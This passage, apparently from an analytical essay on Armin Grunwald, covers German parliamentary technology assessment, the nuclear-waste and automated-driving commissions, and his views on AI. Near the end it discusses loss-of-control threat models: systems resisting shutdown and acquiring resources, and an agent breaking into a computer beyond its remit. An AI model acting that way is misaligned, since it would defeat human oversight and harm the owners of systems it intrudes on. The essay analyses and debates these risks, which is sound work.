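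Other countries organize their technology assessment offices differently. Politicians run the French parliament's office themselves, while the Dutch office belongs to the academy of sciences and has a looser connection to parliament.

### Values in the questions and criteria

Critics of neutrality can point out that values enter a study long before anyone votes on it. TAB's own researchers found a good deal of evidence for this when they analysed 30 TAB reports on digital technology in *Goodbye Expert-Based Policy Advice?* (2021). All 30 appealed to values. Social goals appeared in 18 and economic ones in 17, but ecological goals in only eight. The topic often determined the values, since a study of how much energy computers consume assumes that saving energy is good. Many of the supposed options were recommendations that something "should be done".

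The researchers explained that TAB mostly relies on values that are already in the law or that hardly anyone disputes. That is a fair defence of each value by itself, but a weaker one when values conflict. Twenty-two of the reports involved at least two of the five kinds of value the researchers looked for, yet only a handful openly discussed a conflict between them. Although TAB studies side effects, the reports also tended not to examine in depth those that the policy options might have.

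Grunwald accepts that nobody can strictly separate facts from values. His first reply is that choosing the question is a political act, so parliament does it. His second is that researchers must disclose their assumptions and value judgements so that readers can follow each step of the study. The first reply is convincing because it gives the choice to people whom voters can remove. The second is harder for readers to use, because they can see what a study assumed but not what it would have found under other assumptions. The fusion study openly assessed fusion against the 2045 climate targets, while Günter wanted to know whether investing now would pay off after 2050, when nobody can predict the demand for energy. Both questions are reasonable, but they can lead to different conclusions about fusion.

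Critics such as Delvenne and Parotte, whom Grunwald quotes, argue that TA has to give up neutrality and side with democracy when democracy is under pressure. Grunwald agrees that this can mean acting instead of watching from a distance. This fits his theory, which already makes democratic values part of TA, but it means that TAB can be neutral only between parties that accept democracy. TAB would be in difficulty if a large party did not, though Grunwald reports no harm to it from populist parties so far.

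### Consensus and delay

The rapporteurs of all the parliamentary groups signed the preface to the fusion study, although its conclusions were inconvenient for the CDU/CSU and the FDP. This is evidence that a rule letting any party object does not make reports timid. The rule's effect on the choice of topics is harder to see, because a topic that one party blocks never becomes a report. Grunwald mainly argues that consensus makes every study a study for the whole Bundestag, and he thinks this has spared TAB the party conflict that ended the American office. He admits that balanced reports attract less media attention.

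Seeking consensus may also delay reports. *Towards a possible fusion power plant*, an entry in the database of EPTA, the European network of parliamentary TA offices, dates the project from December 2023 to March 2024. Grünwald presented the work at the Austrian National Bank in Vienna on 20 March (*Auf dem Weg zu einem Fusionskraftwerk*, 2024), more than eight months before the Bundestag's committee accepted it. Editing and the parliamentary calendar may explain part of the gap. In the meantime, the committee held a second hearing, on the legal framework for fusion plants, and reported on a CDU/CSU motion on the same subject (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht*, 2024). The study, which took ten weeks to research, therefore came too late for that debate, though in time for the election campaign and the action plan.

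In an interview in TATuP's *TA Focus* (2026), the committee's chairman, Karl Lauterbach, said that members often decide under time pressure and need prompt, usable findings. Grunwald answers that TAB has become quicker over the past ten years and no longer relies on reports of several hundred pages. The compact studies are the clearest sign of this, but they shorten only the research, and most of the delay to the fusion study came after the research was finished. The errors in that study also suggest that TAB should show a short study to specialists before the committee accepts it, even if this takes another few weeks.

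### Effects on legislation

EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* explains why TAB's influence is hard to measure. Bills never cite the sources that inspired them, and TA is only one of many influences. The table suggests the satisfaction of members of parliament as the first criterion. TAB does well by that standard, since the committee has twice renewed its contract unanimously. But members' satisfaction doesn't show that TAB's work leads to better laws. Also, after each election, 60 to 80 per cent of the committee's members are new and usually know nothing about TAB.

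Grunwald gives three examples of TAB studies that had direct effects. After the study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to fund research into the health risks of nanomaterials. The study of power cuts led to a critical review of civil protection and to measures to protect the public and infrastructure. A study of the switch between summer and winter time reached the European Parliament through the Christian Democrats, and in 2019 the parliament voted to end the clock change, subject to agreement among the member states.

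The first example is the strongest, because the research committee that had received the study also initiated the request. The vote on summer time is weaker evidence, since the German study was only one contribution to a European debate. None of the three examples is a German law traceable to a TAB report. Grunwald does not claim more than this, and says that most studies work indirectly, by helping parties form a view of a new technology before they take a position.

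## Advisory commissions and his public views on AI

TAB sets out options and leaves the choice to parliament. From 2014 onwards, Grunwald also joined commissions, where he had to agree on recommendations with people who often wanted different things.

### A site for nuclear waste

For more than thirty years Germans fought over a plan to bury highly radioactive waste in a salt dome at Gorleben, in Lower Saxony. A 2013 law restarted the search for a site, and the Bundestag set up a commission to work out how the search should proceed before anyone named one. Its members were politicians, scientists and representatives of industry, trade unions, churches and environmental groups. Grunwald was a member from 2014 to 2016, according to the DeGEval curriculum vitae, *Armin Grunwald*, and he and the nuclear safety expert Michael Sailer chaired the working group on criteria for choosing a site. He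 had already edited a book on social research into nuclear waste with Peter Hocke in 2006.

The commission reported in July 2016. It recommended starting the search from a blank map of Germany, with Gorleben still included, and narrowing the choice in three phases on geological grounds. The waste should go into a deep mine that could isolate it for a million years, but people should be able to recover it for 500 years after the mine closed if they discovered a mistake. Parliament wrote the main points into law in 2017, and in 2020 the federal company in charge of the search ruled out Gorleben because of its geology.

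The demand that mistakes stay correctable fits Grunwald's scepticism about forecasts, since nobody knows what engineers will be able to do in 300 years or what people will want then. The law also calls for a search that questions itself as it goes along, a phrase Grunwald used in the title of a 2022 chapter listed by ITAS.

A national committee monitors the search. Its members are public figures chosen by the two chambers of parliament and citizens recruited through a random draw. The committee can inspect official files and criticise the authorities, but it cannot overrule them. Grunwald joined it in 2016 and became co-chair in 2020, according to his Ethics Council profile, *Armin Grunwald*. The law aimed for a decision on the site by 2031, but in 2022 the federal company said it would need until at least 2046, a delay the committee could do little about. Grunwald was still co-chair in 2024.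 Members can serve at most three three-year terms, so he has probably left by now.

### Rules for self-driving cars

In September 2016 the federal transport minister asked an ethics commission which principles should govern automated driving. The former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired it, and Grunwald sat on it with lawyers, engineers, philosophers and managers from the car industry. The commission presented 20 rules in June 2017.

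The best-known rules deal with unavoidable accidents. Protecting people takes priority over protecting animals and property, and the software may not choose between people by age, sex or health. The commission thought programming cars to reduce the overall number of injuries could be justifiable, but it refused to write a formula for weighing one life against another, because such decisions depend too much on the situation. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving includes the ban on choosing by personal characteristics.

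Another rule requires that it always be clear whether the driver or the system is in control, and that the car record this. The rule addresses a problem that later became central to Grunwald's writing on AI. When software comes between a person and an action, it may be hard to say who is responsible.

### The Ethics Council on humans and machines

Grunwald joined the German Ethics Council in early 2021. Its chair, Alena Buyx, welcomed him at a hearing on AI on 25 February (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen*, transcript, 2021). The Bundestag had asked the Council for an opinion on the subject, and Grunwald belonged to the working group that drafted it. The Council published the opinion, *Mensch und Maschine*, on 20 March 2023, after more than two years of work and four months after ChatGPT appeared.

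The 287-page opinion begins by describing people as beings who act for reasons, set their own purposes and have to answer for what they do. Software can outperform them at particular tasks, but the Council thought it lacked intentions and practical reason, the capacity to judge what one ought to do in a concrete situation. In the Council's view, software therefore cannot bear responsibility, however well it imitates a conversation.

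The Council therefore proposed testing whether handing a task to a machine extends or reduces human authorship, meaning people's ability to act on their own reasons and be the source of what they do. The answer may differ for the people involved. At the launch, according to Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (2023), the Council drew special attention to people who are subject to others' decisions. An official who relies on a risk score may get through more cases, while an applicant with an unusual history loses the chance to explain it. The test reveals this conflict but does not determine how much the official's gain should count against the applicant's loss.

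Medicine was one of four fields in which the Council applied the test, along with education, public communication and public administration. A program that looks for tumours in scans takes over a small part of a doctor's work. It may find cancers the doctor would have missed and leave more time for patients, but doctors who rely on it may forget how to read scans or stop checking its results. Psychotherapy chatbots can replace the therapist altogether. They might reach people who would otherwise get no help, but the Council doubted that a program could offer the relationship that therapy depends on. It opposed replacing doctors completely, even where staff are short.

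Grunwald gave his own view in Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's statement *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023). His main concern was automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's result more than human judgement, which he feared could lead to a "creeping loss of human autonomy and freedom". He also warned against praising or condemning AI wholesale. He thought AI could improve human decisions in all four fields, for example by analysing data, provided that qualified people kept control over decisions about someone's fate.

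He has since left the Council. The programme for its autumn conference in October 2025, where he spoke about a scientist's experience of advising politicians, listed him under TAB (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2025). A press release from March 2026 does not list him among the Council's members (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026).

His other seats were less prominent. He has belonged to acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, since 2009, and joined its executive board in 2014. Around 2019 he became chair of the foresight circle that advised the federal research ministry on long-term trends. From 2018 he worked on ethics and law for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-funded expert forum on AI. He held all three posts in 2024, but it is unclear whether he still held them in late 2026. *Armin Grunwald*, a page on the website of Cyber Valley, an AI research network based around Stuttgart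 and Tübingen, links him to the network's public advisory board, which considers the social consequences of its research. The news on that page dates from 2019 and 2020.

### Superintelligence and the people behind it

Grunwald published an article on robots as future housemates in 2003. His popular book *Der unterlegene Mensch* ("The Inferior Human", 2018) is about the future of humanity in the face of algorithms, AI and robots. He distrusts the title's comparison between humans and machines. In the interview by Grunwald and Frigo, he describes a widespread picture of robots as a new species that lacks human weaknesses and will eventually turn into better humans. He traces this picture to decades of science fiction and to everyday talk of robots deciding, learning and showing emotions.

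In the most extreme version of this picture, a superintelligence would surpass people at practically every intellectual task. Some who expect this also expect a "singularity", after which machines would improve themselves faster than anyone could follow. Grunwald thinks people who fear an AI takeover misunderstand what AI is. In his view, it calculates but has no will, intentions or self-awareness. He thinks AI could come to dominate people only if they handed their decisions over to it, which would make them culprits more than victims.

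The mistake also benefits the companies that build AI for business reasons and the governments that build it for security. They choose its characteristics, but anyone who fears "the AI" loses sight of them. Grunwald calls technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt, an ideology of the powerful because it lets them hide their responsibility. He worries that this belief is returning in digital form, and says he sometimes feels like an itinerant preacher when he argues against it. Ordinary people may like the belief too, because if machines will take over anyway, they need not feel responsible for what happens. The title of his 2017 essay refers to their "quiet pleasure" in being marginalised and to the disposal of responsibility.

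He sees the same surrender in hopes that AI will save humanity. Between 2021 and 2023 he published several essays on what he calls quasi-religious fantasies of salvation, one of them with his ITAS colleague Christopher Coenen. In the interview he mentions the transhumanists' dream of "paradise engineering". He says technology has brought enormous benefits but also climate change and weapons of mass destruction, so people should take careful steps towards a better world and stop waiting for the next miracle.

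This is a good reason to distrust grand promises, but a prediction can sound like a religious promise and still come true. Grunwald's own vision assessment breaks a claim about the future into its conditions. By that standard, the next step would be to ask whether a superintelligence is technically possible, a question that saying AI only calculates does not answer.

### Gradual disruption

Grunwald uses "gradual disruption" to describe change that builds up in small steps until something gives way, whereas disruption usually means a sudden break. Metal fatigue, for example, builds up in a bridge that carries traffic until the day it collapses, and the hole in the ozone layer grew for decades before anyone noticed it. He has written several texts on this idea, including *Allmähliche Disruptionen mit KI?* ("Gradual disruptions with AI?", 2023), a short essay for an economics journal.

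In the essay, he describes four ways AI could do such damage. People may adapt to software until they think and act as it requires, losing some of their freedom without noticing. They may also depend on it so completely that a failure or an attack would be catastrophic, because nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. Responsibility may shift from a driver or an official to programmers, managers and regulators until nobody really has it. Finally, the acceleration he fears will make TA too late could also leave regulators permanently behind.

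He presents these as possibilities rather than forecasts. Still, he takes them more seriously than a takeover, which he says has no basis because AI has no will of its own. Gradual disruption needs only convenience and habit. Once people have built their routines around a system, alternatives disappear, skills fade, and the system begins to look indispensable. Psychologists have also found good evidence of automation bias. Grunwald thinks one gradual disruption has already happened. About twenty years ago, many people expected the internet to strengthen democracy, but it has also spread manipulation and hate speech on a scale that threatens democracy.

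A slow process also gives people no obvious moment to resist. It raises a version of Collingridge's dilemma, because mere suspicion does not justify expensive measures or limits on freedom, but better evidence may come too late. Grunwald recommends watching for early signs, keeping spare capacity and preparing a plan B. He does not say which measurements would show that people were losing their freedom. Without them, it is hard to tell a gradual disruption from ordinary dependence on a useful tool such as electricity, which few people would call a loss of autonomy.

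### The case for fearing a loss of control

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI can accept nearly everything Grunwald says about its lack of an inner life. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that the danger comes from competence combined with the wrong objective. A chess program has no desires, but it still takes its opponent's queen. A far more capable system with a real-world goal would tend to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, even if nobody designed it to seek power, because both help with almost any goal. Researchers have not solved the problem of keeping such a system's behaviour in line with human intentions, known as the alignment problem.

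This is the strongest reply to Grunwald, because he moves too quickly from saying that AI has no will to saying that it cannot take control. His complaint that such fears hide the people behind the technology also does not apply to many people who hold them. In a 2026 Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, for example, Russell said that companies should have to prove that their systems are safe and useful to people. He admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft, but his rule would make companies responsible, as Grunwald wants.

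Grunwald's account of gradual disruption even supports the worry about losing control of AI. A loss of control could also begin with poor evidence, be discovered late and pass a point of no return, and he does not think poor evidence is a reason to ignore a danger. The dependence he describes would make a faulty system harder to switch off. Competition could lead to a loss of control that nobody intends, since each developer gains from releasing a slightly more capable system while everyone shares the risk.

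How likely this is remains disputed. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, a moderator asked who saw at least a ten per cent chance that humanity would lose control of AI. Peer (2026) reported in *International researchers warn of loss of control due to Open Claw* that almost everyone raised a hand. But the several hundred attendees were leading critics of AI, so the vote is weak evidence of the actual probability.

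Grunwald's institute, ITAS, has studied the question in a project called *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*. One result was *AI going rogue?* (2026), which reviews the assumptions behind warnings of existential risk. It found that most of the literature treats AI as if it were human and relies on speculation, while few works look at infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. It recommended paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how society uses AI. This is close to Grunwald's position, but a review of assumptions cannot show how a capable system will behave.

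### His views in 2026

In early 2026, Grunwald told Frigo, as he had written in 2023, that AI merely calculates. He said it cannot do technology assessment because it can only extend patterns in old data, it judges relevance by statistical frequency, and nobody can trace how it reaches a result. He added that it cannot include the people affected by a technology, because it can only simulate their views. But he welcomed it as a tool for analysing data and exploring possible futures.

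Some of these arguments are weaker now than when they were made. AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved before, which is more than extending old patterns. Users can also tell them to look for rare signals and check the sources they find, so frequency is now a poor description of how they judge relevance. Mathematics is an easier test than society, though, because computers can check proofs, while a forecast about 2050 cannot be checked yet. The argument about inclusion is the strongest because it does not depend on how capable AI is. Although a simulated patient may raise good objections to a care robot, this does not give real patients a say.

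His example in the interview was a chatbot that answers questions. By 2026 much of the debate concerned agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. Agents make his worry about responsibility more concrete. The user may specify only the goal, while one company supplies the model and another the software around it, so it can be hard to say who chose the step that caused the damage. But agents also weaken his reassurance that AI wants nothing. If an agent breaks into a computer it was supposed to leave alone, the computer's owner has the same problem whether or not the agent had intentions.
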